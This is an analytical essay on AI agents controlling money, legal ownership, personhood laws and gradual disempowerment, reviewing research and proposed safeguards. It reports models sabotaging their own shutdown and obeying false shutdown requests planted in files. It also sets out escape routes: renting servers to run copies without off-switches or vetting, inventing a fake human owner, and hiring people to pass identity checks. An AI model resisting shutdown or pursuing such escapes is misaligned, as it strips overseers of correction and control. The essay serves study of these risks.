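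Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Fable 5 obeyed one. An agent that distrusts unsigned messages is harder to sabotage than one that stops for anybody, but it may also ignore its owner.

An agent running a business would need a way to tell its owner's instructions from a competitor's, such as a signing key. If the owner died or lost the key, nobody could send a valid request to stop. Even if the agent would still obey such a request, it would be about as hard to stop as one that refused.

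Clear instructions also help. Thorstad reports that in the earlier study, where models sabotaged their own shutdown while solving maths problems, the three most capable models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them how to shut down, or why they should.

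These experiments measure compliance during short technical jobs, not whether an agent would give up a profitable business it had run for a year. Still, the best models complied with nearly all the requests, so corrigibility already exists in practice to some degree.

### Which designs would still work

If the travel assistant gained actual control of a wallet, the effect would depend on how its developers had planned to keep the assistant under control.

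| Design | What must stay true | Does control of funds break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | A person decides whether to act on each answer | Yes, because paying is an action |
| Approval of each action | Nothing takes effect without approval | Yes, for anything it can buy with its own money |
| Bounded services | Each job ends, and nothing carries on afterwards | Only if it can use leftover money to start more work |
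| Proved off-switch | The proof covers every copy, and someone can send the signal | Not directly, but it could pay for an uncovered copy |
| Spending limits | Someone or something else enforces the limit | Yes, unless the wallet itself enforces it |
| A non-agentic system that vets an agent | Every action goes through the vetting system | Not directly, but it could pay to run without vetting |
| A corrigible agent | It keeps its disposition, and someone can give valid instructions | No |

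An AI that only gives answers can have a lot of influence over money without holding any. If a customer automatically buys every trip the assistant recommends, the assistant is in effect spending her money. Human control in this design depends on her considering each recommendation before she buys, and no technical restriction on the assistant can make her do that.

*Approval of each action.* The merchant will not charge the traveller without her signature, but the assistant can spend from its own wallet without it. For her to approve every purchase, the developers would have to make the assistant send her those payments for approval too, which would end its sole control of the wallet.

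A translation service would be bounded if it took a fee, paid for the computing it needed and stopped once it delivered the translation. It would still be bounded with a small budget if it had to return whatever was left over, but not if it could keep the surplus and use it to look for more customers.

A mathematical proof that an AI's off-switch works remains valid however much money the AI controls, but it applies only to the program and machine it describes. If the AI rented a second server and ran a copy of itself without the switch, the original switch would still work but would stop only the original. To rule this out, the developers would have to prove that the AI could never make such a copy, which is much harder to state and check.

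A wallet can enforce a spending limit in its own code, even against whoever holds the key. This would slow a theft or a costly mistake, but might not stop an agent from supporting itself. A limit of $50 a day would allow $350 a week, enough to cover the $260 weekly costs in the earlier example. A limit below about $37 a day would eventually stop that agent, but it would also prevent the agent from doing its work.

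The limits themselves also need protection. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) identifies spending limits and lists of approved payees as possible targets for attackers, and warns that insiders may be able to bypass such controls. Allen and colleagues suggest combining limits with automatic "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent's permissions if its rate of spending suddenly jumps. Prevention is especially important on a blockchain because nobody can reverse a completed payment.

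A non-agentic system such as Scientist AI could vet an agent's actions. The agent's money does not affect the probabilities that the system calculates, but the agent could use it to rent a server where nothing checks its actions. The vetting system would have a chance to block the rental, since that is also an action, but if it mistakenly allowed the rental, it might never get another chance to block the agent's actions.

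Vetting also costs money. If the vetting system cost as much to run as the agent's own language model, it would add $150 a week to the agent's $260 in costs. The agent would then have to succeed at 20.5% of its jobs, instead of 13%, to break even. Competition would favour agents without vetting unless customers or regulators insisted on it.

A *corrigible agent* is the only design in the table that works just as well when the AI has its own money, but it needs more from the people in charge. Conitzer points out that they must be able to judge when to shut an AI down, and then do it. Both can be difficult. An owner who receives $5,000 a week from an agent has a strong reason to overlook early signs of trouble.

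The designs that best preserve human control after an AI gains its own money are therefore the hardest to verify. People can easily confirm that an assistant has no wallet, but confirming that it would give one up is much harder.

### What outsiders can still stop

When an operator cannot stop an agent, the companies the agent deals with might be able to. Qu and colleagues recommend focusing on these outside limits, for example by watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing, making fully automated participation more expensive, and checking for humans in sensitive settings. These limits do not depend on the agent's disposition, but somebody has to notice the problem.

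The systems that let agents make small payments mostly use stablecoins. Allen and colleagues note that the issuers Circle and Tether can freeze tokens, and do so when sanctions authorities ask. An agent could instead hold a currency without a central issuer, but many such currencies have unstable prices, and a sharp fall could wipe out much of its savings.

Freezing a wallet works best when investigators can link it to known wrongdoing, so it would be less useful against an agent that nobody had connected with a crime. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) proposes extending existing fraud-detection systems to look for harmful behaviour by agents, and building off switches into the programs that agents use on blockchains.

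Identity checks may be the most effective barrier at present. Allen and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models could do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves onto outside machines, but struggled with identity verification and could not complete the whole process. Checks are less effective if an agent can pay a person to act for it, although investigators could then find that person. Rules on money transfers apply mainly where people exchange digital currency for ordinary money, so an agent that never makes the exchange may avoid them.

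A hosting company could refuse to serve an AI, but it may not know that a customer is one, and it has little reason to ask if the customer pays on time. If it did refuse, an agent that could move its code and memory might find another company, perhaps in another country.

Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". Someone might deploy such an agent deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. They consider this a serious future risk, partly because no single party has the authority or ability to intervene on decentralised infrastructure. They regard how to detect and shut down such agents as an open research question. They also say that operators can still shut down the machines that today's agents run on, whether or not those agents have wallets.

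Qu and colleagues doubt that outside limits can fully solve the problem. They argue that an agent could spread across several companies and countries, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". A calculation supports part of this. Suppose people launch 1,000 self-funding agents, and each has a 2% chance every week of permanently losing its host, accounts or money. About 350 would still be running after a year. If the weekly chance were 10%, about four would be left, so enforcement five times as effective would remove nearly all the agents but probably not every one.

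The distinction is not entirely sharp, though. Qu and colleagues say an agent must earn at least as much as it spends, and outside limits affect both amounts. If identity checks kept the agent in the earlier example out of half its jobs, it would have to succeed at 26% of the rest to cover its costs. If it also had to pay twice as much for hosts that asked no questions, its weekly costs would rise from $260 to $300, and it would have to succeed at 30%. An agent that could not reach the required rate would run out of money even if no authority found it. Strong enough limits could therefore keep self-funding agents of a given ability from lasting, although more capable ones might survive.

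Qu and colleagues are right that no outside limit can rule out such an agent completely. They add that even a few could matter, as early malware did. How much this weakens the case for outside limits depends on what a surviving agent could do. If the danger is spam or small frauds, removing 996 out of 1,000 agents would prevent most of the harm. If a single agent could cause a catastrophe, the remaining four would be too many, and people would have to rely on the agents being corrigible or on never having launched them.

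## Who owns what an AI earns

An AI agent that controls money does not legally own it. Only a legal person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe duties, can own property, and the law treats AI software as a thing. A company is a legal person, so it can own a building, and a passer-by hit by a falling roof tile can sue it. If an AI travel assistant has £20,000 in a wallet that only it can open, a court would have to find another owner for the money.

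### The law as it stands

It is usually easy to tell who owns what an AI earns. Under current law, an AI system and everything it earns belong to the company that created it, as Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026). A firm that built its own travel assistant therefore owns the £20,000, even if the firm cannot spend any of it. When several parties share the work, as Polsia and its users do, their contracts usually set each party's share.

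A court ruling still has to be enforced. If the assistant cheated a customer, a judge could order the return of her £500, but the order would not unlock a wallet whose key is in sealed hardware. She would have to collect from the firm or get help from a company that can freeze the funds.

The owner may also be hard to find. If an operator dies, her rights in the agent ordinarily pass to her heirs, who may not know it exists. An operator who launched an agent anonymously has a good reason to stay hidden, because claiming the money could mean being held responsible for what the agent did.

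When an AI causes harm, the victims have to sue people or companies. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge allowed a product liability claim to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Victims can also sue the company that deploys a system or whoever operates it. Wu notes that regulators can already hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. It remains unclear who should answer for agents that anonymous developers run on decentralised networks.

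Qu and colleagues expect harm to become harder to trace to a particular author as an agent copies itself and changes its own methods. If a copy of a copy of the travel assistant defrauds someone three years after its launch, the developer could argue, with some justification, that she never programmed it to do so.

### Laws that rule out AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. Idaho's law came before ChatGPT, and the public debate about it mainly concerned legal rights for animals and the environment.

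The newer bills concentrate on AI. Missouri's *HB 1769*, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and deny them the status of person or spouse. A House committee text defines a person as a human being or any entity with legal personhood under state law, "explicitly excluding any AI system". According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, under the bill no AI system could own property or bear legal responsibility for its actions, and developers could be liable for design defects that cause harm. The committee approved the bill 10–0 in February 2026, but Missouri was not among the four states that AI Frontiers listed in September as having such a law.

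The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, justifies the bill by saying that God made only humans in his image. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

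Tennessee's law may be narrower than a general ban on AI personhood. It excludes AI systems from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). A company is not a natural person either, so that wording alone would still allow an AI to have a legal status like a company's. But AI Frontiers treats the law as a general ban, and so does AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), which reports that the governor signed it.

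These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights before them. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood through case law. The laws also don't change who actually controls the money. An agent in Idaho that holds its own key can keep paying for its servers, no matter who the state says owns the money.

AI Frontiers considers the bans premature, partly because some form of legal status might later make agents easier to hold to account. A later legislature can repeal a ban, though repeal is often difficult, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that every such law closes the question permanently.

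### A company that software runs

In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American business law might already let software own property in all but name. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a legal person whose internal rules come mostly from a private contract called an operating agreement. It has four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the legal term for an owner.
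2. She writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers money to the company.
4. She resigns as a member.

If this works, the company still owns the money and can make contracts, but no human has the authority to overrule the program. The program owns nothing and needs no legal status.

It is doubtful that a company can survive the last step. Under a model law that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, reply that legislatures wrote these laws for companies with human owners, and that courts would be unlikely to let a drafting gap create companies without human owners. A founder might try to avoid this by having two companies own each other, but a court could object for much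 the same reason.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, agreed in 2018 that the method would work but thought it dangerous. He expected software-controlled companies to be most successful in crime. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they would struggle to identify the ones that no human controlled.

Ordinary companies can already let software make most of their decisions. Andon Market, for example, is a shop with an AI manager, Luna. The company behind the shop has human owners who can remove Luna, and a customer with a complaint can sue the company. Under Bayern's arrangement, customers could still sue the company, but it would have no human owners who could remove the software.

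The laws against AI personhood may not prevent this. AI Frontiers notes that they leave open whether something that is not a person can run a corporation, and suggests that such a company could provide evidence about how AI agents respond to legal incentives. Some newer bills would bar AI systems from corporate office, but the program in Bayern's arrangement holds no office, because the company has bound itself to follow the program's decisions without appointing it to one. A legislature could close the gap more directly by requiring every company to have at least one identifiable human owner.

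### How property rights might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as companies can. They argue that this would make humans safer, whether or not AI systems are conscious. They mean future systems that can carry out long plans, have goals that partly conflict with people's, and are powerful enough to be dangerous in a fight.

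Salib and Goldstein begin with the incentives under current law. A company will want to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The older AI can foresee this, and it has a reason to resist if it wants to keep pursuing its goals. The government would probably side with the company. They therefore model the conflict as a game between humanity and AI, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as a human attack.

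| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and humans face the same choice. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

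Threats of punishment would not deter the AI, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A law against deleting it might help. Suppose the law shifts 1,500 from humans to an AI that obeys them. The AI then prefers obeying, which is worth 1,500, to fighting for 1,000. Humans get 3,500, which is still more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, the law would fail, because they would have to give up at least 1,000 to make the AI obey. That would leave them with at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving it alone. Humans might also repeal the law once it required them to give up too much.

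Trade can make both humans and AIs better off. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. A court can enforce an ordinary sale like this, but it can't enforce a promise never to attack, because a successful attacker could destroy the court. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each deal is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side would have gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

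| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack.

### How much trust and patience the peace needs

Salib and Goldstein chose these numbers for illustration, but the numbers are still useful for testing the argument. Let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that humans will trade and not attack, and let V be the total value to the AI of all the deals it expects. Trading is worth q × V, while attacking is worth q × 5,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000. Trading is therefore better only if

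q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

| Deals expected | Total value to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

If the AI expected 1,667 deals, believing it had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attacked would be enough to make it attack first. If it expected 10,000, it would keep trading even if it thought it was very likely to be attacked. Salib and Goldstein suggest building trust by granting AI systems rights early, while the systems are still weak and humans could exploit them at little risk.

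Both sides also have to be patient. Salib and Goldstein ignore the possibility that a deal next year is worth less than a deal today, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if the value of later deals falls too quickly, no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. For daily deals, that limit is a discount of about 20% a year, which many investors would accept, but for monthly deals it is only about 0.7% a year.

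A chance that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If the AI thought there was a 1% chance each month that it would stop needing people, monthly trade would be worth only about 300 to it. The figures depend on the invented payoffs, but with any fixed gain per deal, a large enough risk that trade will end makes attacking more profitable than trading.

The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already gained from trade. In practice, humans would still have their vaccines after an attack, and the AI would still have the results of its computing. The value of future trade would then discourage an attack, but past deals would do little, so 1,667 peaceful deals would not make the next one safe.

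### Power, courts and human labour

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power. People can control weaker ones, and much stronger ones could defeat humanity while losing little. In their example of the middle case, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have a 50% chance of winning. Each side could expect to get 40% of the resources on average by fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives them more than that.

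If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, war would be worth 76% to the AI and 4% to humans. A peaceful division would still be possible, but it would leave humans with between 4% and 24%. An unequal balance of power therefore need not cause a war, though people might dislike the terms of the peace. But if humans expected the AI to keep getting stronger, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

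The law also has to restrain both sides. Courts would have to uphold an AI's contracts against angry voters and powerful companies, and be able to make the AI pay when it broke one. Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as a single player, but a hostile government or company could attack an AI while everyone else traded peacefully with it.

The most doubtful assumption is that trade with people would stay worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein defend it by appealing to comparative advantage. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour does better to pay an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes an hour, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI short of advanced computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, because people don't need those chips to live.

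This fails if people consume a resource the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They think a more capable AI could solve the shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power, but it might then run short of something else that people need.

They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results make the general mechanism plausible, but the people studied all needed food, land and safety, and could not copy themselves. There is also little theory to compare the model with, since *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an online essay that builds on it, found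 almost no other formal analysis of strategic interactions between humans and AGI.

### What people would give up

Letting AI systems own property would weaken one of the main ways people control them. An operator who has lost access to an agent's wallet can still ask a court to order the agent's hosting company to shut it down. If the agent owned the money and had a right to sue, the court might have to protect the agent from the operator.

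Property rights would also help an agent save. If it could legally own shares and open an account, it would no longer need someone to hold its investments, and could more easily cover its costs from the returns.

Wealth could pass from people to AI systems peacefully and legally. An AI does not retire, raise children or die of old age, so it could reinvest its surplus for as long as its servers kept running. At 5% a year, $10,000 grows to about $1.3 million in a century. AI Frontiers warns that a powerful AI could use property, contracts and control of companies to gain wealth and political power at everyone else's expense. It adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might do so even without legal status.

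Salib and Goldstein agree that rights could increase the danger, mainly if an AI of moderate power used its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer needed or feared people. Without rights, they argue, an AI of moderate power would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. They admit the delay could be disastrous, because people might lose a war they could have won earlier.

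To reduce this risk, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they could not buy weapons or invest in political influence. They would have to report how they used their computing power, and they would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Once an AI had money to lose, a court could fine it for breaking these rules. The fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, because the violation might not yet have harmed anyone.

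Their reply depends on the assumption that conflict is nearly certain without rights. They cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, but resistance by some models in some tests doesn't show that a capable AI would almost certainly attack. The best current models also obey almost all authorised shutdown requests, and an AI that accepts shutdown has no reason to strike first. Giving such an AI property would create a new risk without removing an existing one.

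The argument is stronger for an AI that people already know they cannot correct or control, since the likely alternative is a fight. But Salib and Goldstein would grant rights before such systems exist. They think early rights would do little harm because people could still control weak systems. In their scheme, an AI that needed only more money to become dangerous would count as moderately powerful. A government would therefore have to recognise such systems in advance, and Salib and Goldstein themselves expect that it will be hard to tell when they are about to arrive.

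### A limited legal status

The law could also treat an agent as a person for a few purposes only. Qu and colleagues describe a status under which a court could hear claims against an agent, fine it or order it to stop. The agent would also have to carry insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside to pay for any harm. It would gain no human-like rights. The aim is to give victims a defendant with assets.

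Suppose the travel assistant had to post a £50,000 bond before it could sell anything. A customer it cheated out of £500 could claim on the bond without finding the developer or opening the wallet. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the assistant first and charge more if it seemed unsafe.

Compensation of this kind would work whatever the agent wanted, but deterrence is less certain. AI Frontiers suggests that an agent with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might persuade it to obey the law. This requires the agent to plan ahead and connect the penalty with its actions. An agent that had merely picked up a habit during training of collecting money might continue despite the threat.

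The main worry is that developers would use agents to shield themselves from liability. Suppose a developer receives a total of $5,000 a week from 100 copies of an agent, and each copy keeps a small private wallet for its running costs. If one copy caused $2 million of damage and only that copy were liable, the victims could take its wallet and its bond, but the developer would keep the roughly $260,000 a year she had been receiving. She would therefore have a strong incentive to keep the wallets nearly empty.

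Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts seize an agent's funds while also holding liable the people who enable or profit from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. Company law already deals with a similar problem. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the former federal judge Katherine Forrest explains that liability might pass from an AI with legal personhood to its parent company, depending partly on whether the two had kept their affairs properly separate and whether the AI had acted within the parent's expectations. A rule based on who profits would be harder to avoid than tests like these, which a careful developer could arrange to satisfy.

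Salib and Goldstein leave open how the law should count AI systems, which matters when a system has copies. If each copy were a separate person, an agent could move its savings to another copy before a judgment. But a harmless copy could lose its funds because of another copy's fraud if the law treated them all as one person. A legislature would probably do better to make the copies jointly liable, since they can move money among themselves in seconds.

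Limited status would work best for agents whose developers register them and buy the insurance. Someone who released an agent anonymously would probably do neither.

### Agents without owners

Hu and Fangting call an agent "feralized" if it has lost its owner but kept its abilities. The owner may have died or lost the keys, or may have been an online collective whose members stopped voting. The agent keeps trading, but nobody notices or corrects changes in its behaviour. Over time, the market favours whatever behaviour lets the agent pay its bills. Hu and Fangting compare such agents to free-ranging cats, which kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States simply by being good hunters.

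Their solution is a fictional technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 2035. It requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent passes into common ownership, much as unclaimed property goes to the state in many countries.

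Hu and Fangting then looked for ways to break their rule, playing both its designers and its attackers in dialogue with language models. Thieves could take a living owner's agents by bribing witnesses to declare her dead, or hide an owner's death and keep collecting the income. Worst of all, automatic inheritance could give someone a reason to have the owner killed. As designers, Hu and Fangting responded by adding more witnesses, a waiting period, and a chance for the owner to prove she is alive. They also tightened the checks that owners and heirs are human.

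An agent finally gets around the rule by inventing a human owner. It buys identity credentials on the grey market, hires people to take the biometric tests, and names the fictional person as the heir who will own it. When its real owner dies, ownership passes to this fictional person, so the agent in effect owns itself. The registry still shows a verified human owner, but the agent's victims have nobody to sue. A stricter identity check would help only until an agent, or somebody it hired, could pass it.

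Parts of this story are already possible. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. An agent might not need to invent a person, because it could pay a real one to act as owner in name only. This would also weaken a law requiring every company to have a human owner, but investigators could at least find that person and hold her responsible.

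The imagined standard has a simpler weakness. On an open blockchain, it applies only to agents whose developers choose to adopt it. Hu and Fangting acknowledge this and look to wildlife law for other ideas. Governments could punish people for abandoning agents, as many do for abandoning animals. Websites and currency issuers could refuse to deal with ownerless agents, which would isolate the agents even if nobody could shut them down. Some people might instead want to protect ownerless agents, as American law protects wild mustangs.

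The law could also let anyone who captures an ownerless agent keep it, as it has long done with wild animals. Many people would try to capture an agent with $100,000 in its wallet. Fewer would try if the captor also had to repay the people the agent had defrauded, so a legislature would have to decide whether the victims or the captor got the money first.

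## Whether tools can protect people when other AI systems are autonomous

If a bank's fraud detector can only warn employees, someone else's AI agent may empty a customer's account before an employee sees the warning, even when the detector works as designed. How well tools protect people therefore depends partly on how common autonomous systems become.

At one extreme, a few self-funding agents survive in an economy that people run mainly with tools. Most companies still have a person approve important decisions, and people control nearly all the money. This scenario assumes tools remain competitive in most kinds of work, and that hosting companies, currency issuers and courts will help stop a harmful agent once someone reports it.

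At the other extreme, most transactions pass between agents. A café's agent orders milk from a wholesaler's agent, which books a lorry through a haulier's agent, and the owners see a monthly summary. In this scenario, companies have largely stopped approving individual payments, as one would expect given the pressure to automate, but agents need not fund themselves or disobey their owners.

In late 2026, the economy is much closer to one in which AI systems are tools than to one in which they are autonomous. An analysis for TRM Labs attributed less than $2 million of x402 payments to AI agents, and nobody has publicly shown an AI supporting itself for months by selling useful work.

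### Whether a few agents would matter

Qu and colleagues argue that self-funding agents could have a large effect even if they stayed rare. They point out that early malware, blockchains and botnets (networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely) all seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects.

A small group can do a lot of damage with a botnet. In 2016, attackers used Mirai, a botnet made up largely of hijacked cameras and routers, to make Twitter, Netflix and other websites unreachable for many Americans for hours. The attackers did not pay for the devices or the electricity, whereas an honest self-funding agent has to pay for every copy of itself. At $260 a week each, as in the earlier example, 100,000 copies would cost $26 million a week, and they would all need customers. An agent could avoid the bill by breaking into other people's machines, but it would then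 be running a botnet, which security companies already look for.

Qu and colleagues also chose examples that became important, and many marginal technologies never do.

In other ways, the comparison with malware understates the danger. Traditional malware mostly does what its author programmed it to do, while an agent could change its tactics after seeing which frauds paid best. It could also hire people. Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that sells drugs and recruits human couriers, and they mention *Daemon*, a 2006 novel in which a program outlives its creator and hires killers. Human accomplices would make an agent more dangerous but also easier to trace, since the police can question a courier.

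### Finding and stopping harmful agents

Harmful agents are hard to tell apart from honest customers when they are rare. Suppose a hosting company has a million customers, and ten of them are harmful agents. It uses a tool that catches 99% of such agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest customers. The tool will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 1,000 honest customers. If each account took half an hour to check, employees would need about 500 hours to get through the list. If they closed every flagged account without checking, the company would lose about 100 honest customers for each agent it removed. Few companies would do either unless the law required it.

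Once an attack has begun, speed matters more. Suppose an agent breaks into a bank's online accounts and empties 20 a minute. If the bank's detector notices within five seconds and blocks the transfers itself, the agent empties one or two accounts. If the detector instead alerts an employee who takes 15 minutes to decide whether to block them, the agent empties about 300.

The bank can match this speed without a general-purpose agent by using a program that can only hold a payment until a person reviews it. Card companies already decline suspicious payments automatically. Such a program acts without approval, so it is not a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but it can be one by Aguirre's because it is narrow. Strictly advisory tools would protect people poorly against fast attackers, while narrow automatic defences could do much better. These defences work best where a mistake is easy to undo.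 A bank can release a payment the next morning, but a program that shut down part of a power grid by mistake could do serious harm before anyone corrected it.

Defenders also have an economic advantage, because a self-funding agent has to make money. Suppose a fraudulent message costs the agent one cent to write and send, one recipient in 10,000 falls for it, and each victim loses $500. The agent takes in an average of five cents per message and makes a profit of four cents. If email filters blocked 90% of its messages, it would take in only half a cent per message and lose money. Filters could therefore put the agent out of business without blocking every message.

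This would not stop an agent that paid its bills with honest work while doing harm. It also would not stop an agent that needed only one successful theft, since $270,000 would cover costs of $260 a week for about 20 years.

All of these defences work best if the agent is no more capable than the tools people use against it. In a tool-based economy, people would have far more money and computing power than a few agents, and they could change the rules the agents relied on. A much more capable agent might find ways in that no defensive tool recognised. Defenders would then have to build equally capable AI, and would face the original problem of keeping it under control.

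### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence in an economy where most transactions pass between AI agents, even if no agent ever attacked them. The argument starts from the observation that people influence large institutions both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and simply because the institutions need them.

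A company that needs workers has to pay them, which gives them money to spend on what they want. A government needs taxes, soldiers, officials, and citizens who mostly obey the law without force. Even a dictator needs some cooperation from the population. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers.

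If AI did most of the work, institutions would need people much less. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60% of American output for over a century. If AI replaced them, their share would go mainly to whoever owned the AI systems and computers, unless governments redistributed it.

This could change a government's incentives. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners of capital receive $40. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so it collects $18 from wages and $8 from profits. Now suppose AI doubles output to $200 but cuts total wages to $20. The government collects $6 from wages and $36 from profits, for a total of $42 instead of $26. Only a seventh of that comes from workers, down from more than two-thirds. The government could afford generous payments to its citizens, but it would have less reason to make them because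 it would rely less on taxing their wages.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments, but AI systems make most economic decisions and a growing share of what the economy produces goes to running AI. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task, so the early signs could be misleading.

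They expect the losses to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that money persuading voters and politicians to let them continue, making it harder for governments to protect people's incomes.

AI tools would be little help, because they improve people's decisions without giving them more bargaining power. A trade union with the best AI adviser could still gain nothing from a strike if the employer did not need its members.

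Loyal agents would not be enough either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI systems remain tools under direct human control and owe people duties like those of a professional adviser, including loyalty and openness about their actions. These duties could protect the café's owner from her own agent, but they would not restore the income of a waiter the agent had replaced.

The argument applies even if AI systems hold no money, and Kulveit and colleagues mention only in passing that some might effectively own themselves. But agents with their own money would make the problem worse. If people own the agents, the profits still go to someone who buys food and lives among other people, whereas an agent that kept its profits could spend them all on computing.

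### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks this account leaves out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. He argues that people who saw their influence shrinking would organise, and some would fight. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

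Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of AI could cause a political upheaval before AI has taken over much work. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and concluded that resistance might fail because companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Saying that resistance "might" fail leaves the outcome more open than the phrase "effectively irreversible" might suggest. People also have the most power to prevent disempowerment before they have lost much, because a strike works only while employers still need workers.

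Some governments have also continued to serve their citizens after finding another source of money. Norway was already a democracy when it began receiving large revenues from oil and gas, and it is still one decades later, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in who pays for them. But Norway still needs its people to work, so it is only a partial test.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an online essay, is more optimistic. It uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful groups often cooperate or avoid one another, and that AI systems with goals unlike ours would probably treat us the same way. However, the argument is about agents that are "mutually powerful". If people had lost their economic importance, AI systems would have less reason to cooperate with them.

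People might not need to approve every transaction to stay powerful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that people could concentrate on setting AI systems' objectives and limits, and on keeping the ability to correct, restrict or replace those systems. That is a reasonable goal if agents make most payments, but people would need enough political power to enforce the limits.

### Power without property

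Refusing to let AI systems own property might not keep people in power. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents, which would be far more capable than people, would take power from their owners. He says people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks they could not keep this control over a superintelligent agent, because they would be competing with something faster and better at strategy. On his view, the first company to build one would lose control of it instead of gaining power from it.

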